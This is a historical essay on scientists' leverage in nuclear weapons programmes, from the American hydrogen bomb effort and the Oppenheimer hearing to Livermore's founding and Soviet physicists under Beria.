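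Matterhorn calculated how the fusion fuel would burn, while Los Alamos handled the fuel's compression and the atomic bomb that set it off. Wheeler told Web of Stories that he had about twenty people in all. In a 1952 photograph of most of the team, only Wheeler and the mathematician Solomon Bochner were over 30. When the GAC met at Princeton in June 1951 to review a new design, Ford arrived from an overnight computer run and drew graphs of the results. Physics and History's *The New Super* (2020) quotes Wheeler recalling that he took the rolled-up graphs through a window just after he began his presentation.

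The young staff came from a much larger supply of students. Before the war, the biggest American graduate physics programmes had about 50 students each. Afterwards they had 100, and some had more than 200, partly because the government paid for veterans' education. Bethe credits this training with allowing the Theoretical Division to grow to 35 people during 1950 and to more than 50 by 1954.

Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley supplied more help, so Los Alamos could still borrow staff from one university when scientists at another refused. Two of the laboratory's physicists, Hugh Bradner and Herbert York, flew to Los Alamos in February 1950 to find out what was needed. The laboratory eventually provided 54 scientists and technologists for a single experiment in the 1951 tests.

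The scientists already at Los Alamos did not threaten to stop work either. When Bethe visited around April 1, 1950, and tried to defend the GAC's position, he met "almost universal hostility". The people who objected most were mostly outside the laboratory, so they could refuse to join but had no current work to withhold. They also named no conditions for joining, so the government could not have won them over with a concession short of giving up the bomb.

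### Bethe's return, and the belief that someone else will do it

Bethe was among the first people Teller asked. In Teller's account, Bethe agreed to come, Oppenheimer then telephoned him, and the three met soon afterwards. Bethe declined a few days later. He remembered having "the greatest misgivings" from the start. He criticised Truman's decision in *Scientific American* in April 1950, but was taking part in the work by that summer.

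Hans Bethe explained in his 1954 essay that he had hoped to prove that nobody could make thermonuclear weapons. A convincing proof would have applied to the Soviet Union as well and made both countries safer. This hope explains why he returned in 1950, but not why he stayed after the spring of 1951, when he admitted that it was no longer tenable. He was back at Los Alamos in early 1952, helping to design the first full test. Writers often quote his later remark that somebody else would have worked on the bomb if he had not. That reason fits the second period better, although people may find such a reason more comforting in hindsight than they did when they made a troubling choice.

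Scientists who believe that someone else will do the work are less likely to refuse it, because they expect refusing to change nothing. In a hypothetical case, a job needs six physicists and ten are able to do it. One person's refusal stops the job only if exactly four of the other nine also refuse. If each of the nine has a one in five chance of refusing, the tenth person's choice has about a 7 percent chance of mattering. If each has an even chance, that rises to about 25 percent. A physicist who expects colleagues to take the job therefore has little practical reason to refuse it, and all ten may take it for this reason, even though any five of them could have stopped it by refusing together. In the terms used earlier, a belief that *d* is small reduces *p*.

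Even if every American physicist had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, Soviet physicists might have built it. Ford joined largely because he thought the world would be safer if the United States had it first. American physicists could have overcome the fear of being replaced by a colleague by refusing together, but their refusal would not have stopped the Soviet Union. The GAC minority proposed a pledge meant to address this problem by having both governments refrain from developing the bomb.

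Neither version of the belief matters to someone who thinks building such a weapon is wrong whoever does it. But someone who refuses for that reason may accept that their refusal has no effect on whether the bomb exists.

### Did reluctance delay the bomb?

By 1952 the two sides were arguing about the programme's history. In April Teller told Acheson that Los Alamos had known in 1946 that the Super would work and had not tried hard enough since. In August he wrote that progress had been much too slow for seven years, and that the work done since Truman's order had also been narrower than national security required. He counted only three senior people who had worked on thermonuclear weapons between the spring of 1946 and January 1950, each for part of the time. Wheeler blamed "professional hand-wringers" for keeping the programme from getting under way.

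Bethe argued in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) that the programme had been pursuing a design that did not work. The 1946 plan was to ignite a mass of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, using some tritium to help it ignite, and let the burning spread. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked the tritium estimate with one assistant and no fast computer, and found that the design needed far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that the burning would probably not spread through pure deuterium anyway. Bethe wrote that by the end of 1950 every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong.

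Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found another approach, in which energy from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel to a high density before it burns. Ulam had his part of the idea while trying to improve atomic bombs. Bethe thought that no logical series of steps from the old design would have led to the new one, and that harder work probably could not have produced the invention sooner.

Adding staff can speed up a job if the employer knows how to divide it into tasks. In 1949 the obvious tasks, such as making tritium and calculating how deuterium would burn, were for the old design, which didn't work. A hundred more physicists would have finished those tasks sooner, but finishing them would not have produced a working bomb. The programme needed a new idea, and a manager could not assign anyone to produce it because nobody knew what it would be.

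Still, Bethe was defending his side of a political quarrel, and his argument doesn't make staff numbers irrelevant. He conceded that more theorists might have exposed the old design's failure by the autumn of 1949. Teller's complaint about narrowness also has some merit, because a larger and more varied group is more likely to come across a good idea. John von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, had proposed a form of compression by radiation in 1946, though Wellerstein reports that modern scholars consider their design confused and do not think it contributed materially to the final weapon. But if nobody can predict when an invention will come, Bethe could not be sure that a bigger staff would have had to wait until 1951 for this one.

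Teller and Ulam wrote up their idea in March 1951, thirteen months after Truman's order. If Bethe was right that work then proceeded at maximum speed, physicists who declined to join after the order cannot have delayed the bomb by more than thirteen months. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because the new design also needed better atomic bombs, which Los Alamos was only beginning to master in 1950 or 1951, and fast computers, which became available in 1951 and 1952. York, who published Bethe's essay as an appendix to his book on the dispute, doubted that a delay would have been disastrous. He argued that if the United States had held back until the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, it would have responded with a large programme that had broader support than the 1950 one.

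The new idea also changed the advisers' position. In June 1951 the GAC backed rapid development, and according to testimony that Bethe cites, it would never have opposed the Super in 1949 if the new design had been the proposal. That is hard to reconcile with six members' statement that the weapon should never exist. Either technical doubts had mattered more to the members than their moral language suggested, or they had stopped pressing a moral objection once the president had decided and the bomb looked feasible. Ford recalls in *Building the H Bomb* that his colleagues at first explored the idea alongside others and made it their main design within three months.

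Teller was an inventor of the new design, but Los Alamos carried out its first full test without him. In September 1951 the laboratory urged him to direct the theoretical work on the test. He wanted an earlier date and distrusted the people in charge, so he left, and then campaigned for the second weapons laboratory that opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. The test, code-named Mike, took place on schedule on November 1, 1952, with a force of about ten million tons of TNT. Bethe thought that if Los Alamos had accepted Teller's date, it would have had no time for a redesign that proved necessary in March, and the test would very probably have failed. Bethe also believed that only Teller's persistence had led to the new concept. Teller may therefore have been irreplaceable until the idea was on paper, but Los Alamos could do without him six months later.

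### The case against Oppenheimer

The quarrel over delays to the hydrogen bomb became part of a case against Oppenheimer. William Borden, chief of staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, had his assistants compile a secret 91-page history of the programme. According to Wellerstein, he wanted to show that the AEC, and Oppenheimer in particular, had neglected the bomb or even sabotaged it. In late 1953 Borden told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance that December. Most of the charges concerned his past communist associations, but the AEC also alleged that he had persuaded other outstanding scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb and had slowed its development.

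There was little evidence that Oppenheimer actively discouraged scientists from joining the project. In Teller's own account of the meeting with Bethe, Oppenheimer took no strong stand, at least openly, and said that perhaps they should work on the bomb with less secrecy. He had told Conant shortly before the GAC meeting that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". When Princeton consulted him about Matterhorn, he supported it. He may still have influenced recruitment without asking anyone to stay away, because physicists knew what he thought and many of them admired him.

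The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, repeated that there had been no delay, because in January 1950 there was no clear technical programme to follow. Oppenheimer said the GAC had told the AEC that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, then read him the sentence stating that the Super should never be produced. Oppenheimer admitted, in the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the annex opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort.

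The hearing board held Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him because it believed his support would have encouraged other scientists to join the project, though it did not find that he had urged them to stay away. It voted two to one to recommend that he lose his clearance. The AEC agreed in June 1954, but cited his character and associations rather than his views on the hydrogen bomb. The board's reasoning implies that a scientist's influence on his colleagues' willingness to work could matter to the government even when it no longer needed his own work.

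By the time of Oppenheimer's security hearing in spring 1954, the AEC could remove him without delaying work on the hydrogen bomb. He had left the AEC's General Advisory Committee in 1952, and Los Alamos had built and tested hydrogen bombs without him. That same spring, it was testing designs that aircraft could carry. In July 1943, when security officers objected to many of the same associations, Groves had ordered them to clear Oppenheimer at once because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

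The AEC was more lenient with Wheeler. On an overnight train to Washington in January 1953, while he was running Matterhorn B, he lost a document describing the new bomb's main principles. He received only a reprimand. Wheeler was still useful to the programme, but he had also supported the hydrogen bomb from the start and was helping Borden's staff with their history, so scarcity alone cannot explain the difference.

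## 1951–1958: Livermore, a second weapons laboratory staffed by newcomers

By the time the AEC ended Oppenheimer's clearance in June 1954, it had been funding a second weapons laboratory for almost two years. The laboratory was on a former naval air base at Livermore, about 40 miles southeast of Berkeley. Few of its staff had designed a bomb before they arrived.

Two earlier projects of Ernest Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory gave the AEC a site for Livermore and a group of young physicists who had already worked on a weapons test. The traditional account of Livermore's founding leaves these projects out. It describes a conflict between Teller and his Air Force allies, who wanted a new laboratory for the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC, who tried to protect Los Alamos. Hacker considers this account partisan and incomplete rather than wrong.

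### What Berkeley already had

The weapons laboratory took over a site first used for a particle accelerator project. In early 1950 uranium was scarce and the hydrogen bomb seemed to need a great deal of tritium, so Lawrence proposed to make tritium and plutonium with an accelerator. The AEC approved a prototype little more than a week after Truman's order. Its vacuum chamber, 60 feet long and 60 feet across, was too big for Berkeley, but the Navy was willing to hand over the empty base at Livermore. The accelerator never ran without trouble. Prospectors then found large uranium deposits in the United States, and the AEC cancelled the programme in August 1952. Lawrence later estimated that the project had saved a year or perhaps two in setting up the weapons laboratory.

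The people came from the experiment for which Berkeley had lent Los Alamos 54 scientists and technologists. It was part of Operation Greenhouse, a series of four tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1951. In the third test, George, an atomic bomb was to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel, and the Berkeley team had to measure the temperature of the burning fuel from the x-rays it gave off. The team assembled the electronics and a 200-foot vacuum pipe at Livermore, then rebuilt the experiment on Enewetak Atoll. The explosion on May 9 destroyed the detectors in a fraction of a second, but the readings had already travelled through buried cables to a recording station. Hugh Bradner, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team with Herbert York, who had received his doctorate only in 1949. The group soon broke up, and most of its members went back to research.

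These people had learned to measure an exploding bomb, which is a different skill from designing one. But Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor as AEC chairman, both later testified that the group had helped change their minds about a second laboratory. Dean called its members "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows". York thought the Berkeley plan had changed the argument because it needed little money at first and came with people ready to start. It also meant the new laboratory would not have to take its first staff from Los Alamos.

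Both men gave this testimony at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954. Oppenheimer had an interest in showing that he had not obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and Dean may have preferred to remember being persuaded by a good argument rather than defeated politically. Hacker himself writes that by early 1952 the AEC could no longer resist the pressure for a second laboratory. The Berkeley group therefore better explains why the AEC chose Livermore and could act so quickly than why it gave in to that pressure.

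### Teller, Murray and the Air Force

Before Teller campaigned for a new laboratory, he tried to gain control of part of Los Alamos. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* cites a March 1951 letter to the AEC from Bradbury, the Los Alamos director. Teller had offered to stay if Bradbury put him in charge of a separate thermonuclear division. Bradbury wrote that most of the laboratory's scientists would rather see Teller remain in Chicago than have the laboratory rearranged to his liking. Teller had just helped invent the hydrogen bomb design that would work, but he could not get his terms because Bradbury would have lost the goodwill of the other scientists by accepting them.

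That spring Teller also sent Dean a 13-page plan for a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The laboratory would start with 50 scientists and reach "fairly routine operation" by the spring or summer of 1952. Fermi remarked that Teller had little grasp of the work needed to turn a brilliant idea into a finished weapon. Teller left Los Alamos that autumn. Years later he told Strauss that he could not decently argue for a second laboratory while he worked at the first.

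In December 1951 Teller put his case to the GAC, which turned him down. Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, was disappointed by the committee's attitude and asked Lawrence to consider a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence liked the idea and sent York around the country to hear what Teller and other supporters wanted. In February 1952 Lawrence showed Teller the Livermore site.

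Meanwhile the Air Force was helping Teller reach officials who outranked the AEC. Tom Ramos, in *The Second Weapons Lab*, attributes this mainly to David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who knew Lawrence's circle from wartime radar work. Griggs brought Teller onto the Air Force's science board, then helped arrange for him to brief the secretary of defense in March 1952. Teller next briefed a group from the National Security Council that included Dean and Secretary of State Acheson, and Acheson supported a new laboratory. Dean wrote in his diary that Teller had "end-runned it again". The Air Force had also explored setting up its own laboratory near Chicago, although Griggs had to ask Pentagon lawyers whether that would be legal.

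One threat to resign came up in this dispute, but it is doubtful that anyone made it. Murray accused Dean of claiming that Bradbury would quit if the AEC created a second laboratory. During a visit to Albuquerque, Murray called Bradbury to his hotel room and asked him about it, and Bradbury denied making the threat.

On May 27, 1952, the AEC decided to ask the University of California, which ran both Los Alamos and Lawrence's laboratory, to carry out measurements and test components for the hydrogen bomb programme. York's first formal plan was for a staff of as few as 81. Ramos writes that Teller suspected the arrangement was a charade to satisfy the Pentagon. Teller threatened to quit unless the laboratory could design thermonuclear weapons itself. Lawrence talked him out of leaving, and Dean also met his demand.

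Teller's second threat should have been weaker than his first, because replacing him would have caused less delay. Livermore had not yet opened, and York could have run a measurement programme without him. According to Ramos, Dean conceded because he did not want to antagonise the admirers Teller had gained in the Pentagon. The government also lost little by conceding, since it got more weapons research than it had asked for. A scientist who threatened to leave unless the laboratory did less weapons research would not have had such allies in the Pentagon.

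Even so, politicians were still careful with scientists in the spring of 1952. Senator McMahon wanted Oppenheimer off the GAC, but according to FBI records cited by Brotherhood of the Bomb, he feared how other scientists would react to an open break. He proposed an exchange of letters in which Oppenheimer would decline another term. Two years later the AEC put Oppenheimer through a formal hearing. Livermore can explain little of this change, because none of its bombs had worked by the spring of 1954.

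### Three failures

Livermore opened on September 2, 1952, with 123 employees, about 50 of whom were still working in Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000. Lawrence had chosen York, who was in his early thirties, to run it. According to the laboratory's own history, York's office was in the x-ray room of the base's old infirmary, where lead shielding kept anyone from overhearing secret conversations.

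York recruited heavily through his Berkeley connections. He also added fusion energy research to the programme, partly as a "drawing card" for people whom weapons alone might not attract. Reluctance to work on bombs was thus still a practical problem for a recruiter, but York met it by offering a choice of research, without needing to offer a say over how the government would use the weapons.

Livermore's staff grew to 300 by the end of 1952 and to 1,000 by the end of the lab's first year. Its budget reached $14 million in 1954, twice the previous year's. For comparison, the university's regents had heard in January 1952 that Los Alamos would cost about $41 million a year.

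The designers began by reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Their first device, Ruth, failed, leaving more than half of its 300-foot steel tower in Nevada standing. The second, Ray, also failed when they fired it eleven days later on a 100-foot tower. According to legend, they had chosen the shorter tower to make sure that the explosion would destroy it. Supporters of the laboratory had promised fresh thinking, and Bradbury asked, "Where are the new ideas?", according to *Koon* (2020) on Ramos's blog. In 1954 Livermore tested its first thermonuclear device, Koon, in the Pacific, and it yielded 100 kilotons instead of the expected megaton. In the same series, Los Alamos successfully tested a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, which was far easier to turn into a usable weapon than the liquid fuel of 1952.

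After Koon, the leaders of the two design teams, John Foster and Harold Brown, told the staff that they were abandoning the line of research Teller had set, according to *Mr. Innovation* (2020), another of Ramos's essays. Their fission designs worked the following spring, though this does not prove that Teller's direction had caused the earlier failures. Within two years, the younger designers had become confident enough to overrule the most experienced person at the laboratory.

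### How long did it take to train them?

The dates below come mainly from Livermore's own history and from Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998).

| Date | Time since opening | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 1953 | 7 months | The first two fission devices fail |
| Spring 1954 | About 1½ years | The first thermonuclear device fails |
| Spring 1955 | About 2½ years | Fission designs succeed in Operation Teapot |
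| September 1955 | 3 years | First warhead assignment, for the Navy's Regulus II missile |
| 1956 | About 4 years | Thermonuclear designs succeed in Operation Redwing |
| June 1957 | Nearly 5 years | The Navy assigns Livermore the Polaris missile warhead |
| July 1960 | Nearly 8 years | The Navy receives the first 16 Polaris warheads |

The Navy never deployed Regulus II, but the warhead design was used in a bomb for carrier aircraft. Science & Technology Review (2002) lists that first assignment as a joint one with Los Alamos, so 1956 or 1957 is a better date for Livermore's independence. Good physicists with little design experience therefore needed about two and a half years to produce a working bomb, and four to five years to become a supplier the military would trust with an important weapon. Teller's plan had allowed about one year. For those who had joined the measurement project in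 1950, the learning period was two years longer.

These figures probably overstate how long successors would have needed to keep an existing programme going. Dean's concerns had led to an unwritten rule that Livermore should not duplicate Los Alamos designs. If the Los Alamos scientists had left in 1952, the AEC would have told the newcomers to copy designs known to work, and they would have had no reason to start with ideas their predecessors had rejected.

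In other respects the newcomers had an easy time. Los Alamos remained open, and its staff could explain things that were not in the reports. Teller knew the theory of the hydrogen bomb as well as anyone. The accelerator project had already paid for the site, and Berkeley was an unusually good place to find young physicists. A group that had to replace Los Alamos after a walkout would have lacked the help of its staff and perhaps Teller's as well. It might plausibly have managed small changes to existing bombs within one to three years, and new designs as good as those of Los Alamos within about five. These figures are guesses, since nobody has tried it. Either delay would have mattered to a government that feared the Soviet Union, although it could still have relied on the bombs it had.

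### Two laboratories and one customer

After about 1957, a refusal by one laboratory would have caused a much shorter delay than before. The government could have moved the work to the other, which already had designers, computers, security clearances and experience of testing. Until then, Livermore was a poor alternative, and a Los Alamos physicist who watched its failures in 1953 and 1954 had no reason to feel replaceable. In bargaining theory, an outside option matters only once it is good enough to take, so Livermore should have had little effect on what Los Alamos could demand in those years.

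A second laboratory also makes it harder to refuse. Suppose that winning a new warhead is worth 6 units to a laboratory, in budget and prestige, and that preventing the weapon is worth 10 to its staff. A laboratory with no rival would refuse. Suppose instead that there are two laboratories with these preferences. If both accept, each has an even chance of the contract, worth 3 on average. If only one refuses, the other gets 6 and the refuser gets nothing, since the weapon is built anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the other laboratory refuses. Refusing is then worth 10*q*, and accepting is worth 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so refusing is better only if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Two laboratories that both dislike the weapon may therefore build it because neither trusts the other to refuse. Los Alamos and Livermore did not trust each other much. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account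 of the rivalry says that its scientists resented their new colleagues from the outset and were gleeful when Livermore's first tests failed.

There is no sign that either laboratory considered refusing a weapon on moral grounds in these years. The closest either came to a refusal was a technical objection at a Navy study group in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1956. The Navy then planned to put four 80-ton missiles on each submarine by 1965, because existing thermonuclear warheads were too heavy for smaller missiles. As Teller remembered it, the Navy asked for a small, light warhead of about one megaton, and everyone present, including the Los Alamos representatives, said it could not be done in the near future. Teller promised that Livermore would deliver it in five years. He recalled that his colleagues were alarmed when he told them. The Navy gave Livermore the job, and in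 November 1960 the first Polaris submarine went on patrol with 16 missiles.

Officials who depend on one laboratory have trouble telling whether its scientists can't do something or would rather not. Scientists who dislike a project can stress its difficulties, perhaps without noticing, and Teller suspected Los Alamos of something like this over the hydrogen bomb. Once there is a second laboratory, officials can ask it too, which weakens the influence scientists have without making any threat. Competition also rewards the more optimistic answer, whether or not it is right. Teller's promise turned out well, but the promises behind the Ruth, Ray and Koon tests had not, and Livermore's budget doubled anyway.

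*Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's 1995 thesis on the two laboratories, explains their strategies by military demand, congressional support for competition, the informal rule against duplication and Livermore's position as the second laboratory. Francis later told the *New York Times* that rivalry between the laboratories had driven innovation in the arms race at least as much as rivalry with the Soviet Union (Markoff 2011, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*). She thought competition between the laboratories had made Livermore more entrepreneurial and more willing to take risks. Her comparison of the two rivalries is hard to test, because Congress would probably not have paid for two laboratories without a Soviet threat. Her narrower point, that the second laboratory had to offer something the first did not, fits the Polaris case well. By the end of the 1960s,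 Livermore had designed most of the warheads in the American strategic stockpile.

The rule that came out of Dean's concerns also prohibited Livermore from competing with Los Alamos for staff. This limited the bargaining power that designers could have gained from being able to leave one laboratory for the other. The University of California managed both laboratories and the AEC paid for both, so a designer who fell out with the AEC had nowhere else in the country to design nuclear weapons. Designers still faced something close to a monopsony, even though the government had gained a second supplier.

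### Did Livermore replace anyone?

Los Alamos scientists never went on strike, and they built the first hydrogen bombs themselves. Livermore contributed nothing to the Mike test, which took place two months after it opened. The AEC founded Livermore because powerful people thought work on the hydrogen bomb was going too slowly, and because the armed services wanted more kinds of weapon than one laboratory could easily design. The Air Force wanted large bombs, while the Army and Navy wanted small ones. Livermore is therefore poor evidence of what the government would have done if its designers had refused to work, but it is better evidence of what the government could have done, which affects how strong a threat to leave would have been.

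Distrust of scientists played some part in Livermore's founding. Ramos writes that the Air Force considered Los Alamos guilty by association with Oppenheimer after he took part in a study that favoured small battlefield weapons for the defence of Europe. An employer that seeks a second supplier because it dislikes advice connected with the first is protecting itself against its experts' opinions, even if none of them has threatened to leave.

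Livermore's dependence on Los Alamos is a stronger objection. Its hydrogen bombs used Teller and Ulam's idea, and its small fission weapons combined elements of earlier designs. Without Los Alamos, Livermore would have had to discover much of this itself. But the government owned those designs and could give them to anyone it cleared. The people at Los Alamos could have refused to help with the parts that were hard to write down. That might have delayed Livermore by a year or two at the start, but it would have mattered less with each test Livermore carried out.

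The rule against duplication restored some of the bargaining power that scientists had lost through competition between the laboratories. In August 1953 York proposed that Livermore should work on small fission weapons, while Los Alamos was busy with large hydrogen bombs for the Air Force. As each laboratory specialised, its people became harder to replace in their own line of work. But the government limited this specialisation. According to the National Academies, the two laboratories routinely took part in formal design competitions during the decades of nuclear testing, so officials could often compare two designs for the same weapon.

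Each laboratory also became a political force. By 1958 Livermore had about 3,000 employees and a budget of $55 million, and its leaders were promoting "clean" weapons, which would produce less fallout. This helped them argue against a ban on nuclear tests, because perfecting such weapons required more tests. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* records that a visitor came away talking about "the gleam in the scientists' eye". In June 1957 Lawrence, Teller and a third scientist testified in Congress and arranged to see President Eisenhower. Few opponents of a weapon ever had such access. The three owed it to their standing and to a large institution with friends in Congress and the armed services, not to any threat to stop work. Even so, a moratorium on testing began on November 1, 1958, and Livermore hired another thousand people while it lasted.

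## 1943–1968: the Soviet weapons scientists

A Soviet physicist had no private university to move to, as an American physicist leaving Los Alamos did, because the state ran the universities and research institutes. The state also decided who could travel abroad. Under this strict monopsony, scarcity was almost the only source of bargaining power for Soviet physicists, and at first they were very scarce. In August 1940 Abram Ioffe, head of the Leningrad institute where many of the country's nuclear physicists had worked, sent the Academy of Sciences a memo on the leading specialists in uranium research. Il'kaev and Ryabev (2022) note that he foresaw who would lead the later bomb project.

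Igor Kurchatov took charge of the Soviet bomb project in early 1943. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian David Holloway estimates that the project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, though most of them mined uranium or built plants.

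The state did not force every physicist to join the bomb project. Andrei Sakharov, later the leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, refused twice before he was drawn into thermonuclear research in 1948. Holloway says that people could refuse, but that objecting to the bomb in public would have been dangerous. Most of those who joined probably had no objection. They felt that the Americans, who had built and used the bomb first, bore the main responsibility, and Sakharov wrote that he had believed his country needed a deterrent. So in the early years, few of these scientists wanted to bargain over how the bomb would be used.

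### Kapitsa's resignation

Pyotr Kapitsa was the most prominent scientist to leave the project. He had worked in Cambridge for 13 years until 1934, when Soviet officials stopped him from returning after a visit home. By 1945 he had invented a machine for making liquid oxygen and ran the government department that put it into production. That August he and Kurchatov became the only scientists on the nine-member Special Committee that oversaw the bomb project. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police.

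On October 3 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain of Beria's rudeness and asked to leave the committee. He wrote again on November 25, comparing Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but does not understand the score. He proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, and that the project should concentrate on one method instead of trying several. According to The New York Review of Books, people in the West believed that he had refused to work on the atomic bomb. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, reads the letters as an attempt to gain more control of the project and suggests that the talk of resigning may have been rhetoric. This reading, in which Kapitsa raised no objection to the weapon, fits the letters better.

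Stalin accepted the resignation in December. He could spare Kapitsa because Kurchatov had led the work for almost three years, and because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first bomb. It was ready in August 1949, about two years later than Kurchatov had first planned. Holloway mentions problems with uranium enrichment and plutonium production, including a year-long reactor shutdown. Kapitsa was good at turning inventions into industrial equipment and might have shortened these delays, but there is no clear sign that his absence caused any of them.

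Because one employer controlled all of Kapitsa's posts, a quarrel over the bomb could put his oxygen work and his institute at risk too. Kurchatov's notes of a meeting with Stalin in January 1946 record misgivings about whether Kapitsa and three other physicists were working for the good of the country. That spring a state commission found only slight defects in Kapitsa's newest oxygen machine. The government then ordered a wider review and added three engineers whom Kapitsa considered his scientific opponents. In August he lost both the oxygen department and the physics institute he had founded. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria was probably behind this, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the man who took over the oxygen department had been campaigning against Kapitsa for a year. Kapitsa's son told PBS that Stalin supported his father in certain matters. Kapitsa worked in a makeshift laboratory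 at his country house until Beria's arrest in 1953, and regained his institute in 1955.

### Did Beria keep substitutes?

There is better evidence that Beria duplicated teams than for the story that he had a stand-in ready for each leading scientist. Kozhevnikov reports that the project's leaders gave similar tasks to two separate groups and compared the results, and he suggests that Beria may have wanted to keep the scientists dependent on him. In 1948 the government also set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb, one under Yakov Zeldovich and one under Igor Tamm. Only Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's information about the American design. Sakharov, who was in Tamm's group, thought of the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

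Haste is enough to explain these arrangements, since the Manhattan Project had also pursued several methods at once. Beria had another reason to want a second opinion, because he could not judge the physics and did not trust the people who could. When a scientist showed him a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini whether the explosion looked the same. A second group would have let him check the first group's work without understanding the physics himself.

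Some of the substitutes were imaginary. Kurchatov used intelligence from the Manhattan Project but had to hide its source, so many of his scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. This belief gave them less reason to refuse the work, as a similar belief did in the American hydrogen bomb programme.

Holloway also recounts a rumour that, before the first test, Beria listed the punishment each scientist would receive if it failed. Holloway does not believe the rumour, and nobody has found the list. Such a list would show that Beria was ready to punish the scientists, but not that he could replace them.

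Anatoly Aleksandrov took over as director of Kapitsa's institute. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, Tamm returned to academic work after the 1953 test, and Sakharov took over his post at the weapons laboratory. A senior designer could therefore leave if a successor was already on the staff.

### The physics conference of 1949

In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had genetics condemned at a meeting of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Physicists at Moscow University, who resented the Academy of Sciences' power over their field, saw a chance to attack its members in the same way. For years ideological critics had accused relativity and quantum mechanics of "idealism", the error in Soviet Marxism of treating mind as more basic than matter. That November the ministry of higher education drafted a proposal for a national conference on the problem.

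*President of Stalin's Academy* (Kozhevnikov 1996, under the spelling Kojevnikov) uses archives to trace the preparations for the conference. The organising committee held 41 sessions in three months and planned for 600 participants. Its draft resolution accused Ioffe and the theorist Lev Landau of obsequiousness towards the West, and Kapitsa of "cosmopolitanism", a charge that officials at the time made mostly against Jews. It also criticised two physicists for using and spreading idealistic aspects of physical theories. The conference would have changed who held power in Soviet physics, but Kojevnikov does not think it would have banned a theory.

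The meeting never took place. The opening date of March 21, 1949, passed, and on April 9 the Communist Party's Secretariat postponed it without setting a new date.

A well-known story credits the bomb with the conference's cancellation. In one version, which Ludwik Kowalski passed on in a post to a physics mailing list, Beria suggested a purge of quantum mechanics and relativity, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design was based on both. Beria told Stalin, and the conference was cancelled. The only source for this version is Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin, who told it to another physicist, who published it in 2001.

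Kojevnikov found no document to support the story, which Holloway's book accepts. He also doubts that anyone could have argued, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kurchatov had not yet produced a bomb, and there is no sign that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision. Kojevnikov credits the Academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, with a quiet bureaucratic manoeuvre, although his evidence for this is also indirect.

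The lack of a document is only weak evidence against Golovin's story, since a conversation of this kind would probably have left none. Georgy Malenkov belonged to both the Secretariat and the Special Committee, so at least one of the people who postponed the meeting knew how much the government needed its physicists, whether or not Kurchatov warned anyone. The organisers' criticism also spared the leaders of the bomb project. Kojevnikov himself reports that it spared people who worked on the bomb, though this is not quite right, because Landau's group was doing calculations for it. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the bomb effectively as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and so saved physics from the fate of biology. Even if Golovin's story is wrong, the bomb very probably helped to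 protect physics.

Scarcity protected individuals more visibly. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory, got into trouble for defending genetics. Yuli Khariton, who ran the laboratory, told Holloway that he had asked Beria to leave Altshuler there. Beria asked Khariton whether he really needed him, Khariton said yes, and the matter ended. Khariton is the only source for this exchange. He was also vulnerable, as a Jew with a Cambridge doctorate and a mother in Jerusalem, but he remained scientific director until 1992.

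The state also paid weapons scientists well. After the 1953 test, Sakharov received the Hero of Socialist Labour medal, a Stalin Prize and a luxurious country house. But in 1946 the government had raised salaries for scholars in every field, including the humanities, so the scarcity of weapons scientists cannot explain all of the physicists' privileges.

### Sakharov and the tests

Sakharov began to feel responsible for the weapons after the test of a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, when he saw birds with burnt-out eyes writhing on the ground. In his memoirs he recalls proposing a toast that evening to bombs that would explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, answered with a bawdy joke about an old man who prays for strength and guidance. The man's wife tells him to pray only for strength, because she can do the guiding. Sakharov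 took the joke to mean that the scientists would have no control over how their weapons were used.

In the same year the government opened a second weapons laboratory in the Urals, later known as Chelyabinsk-70. Unlike Livermore, its American counterpart, it started with experienced designers. Its scientific head, Kirill Shchelkin, had been Khariton's deputy, and other designers moved with him. The government could now assign the design of a weapon to either laboratory.

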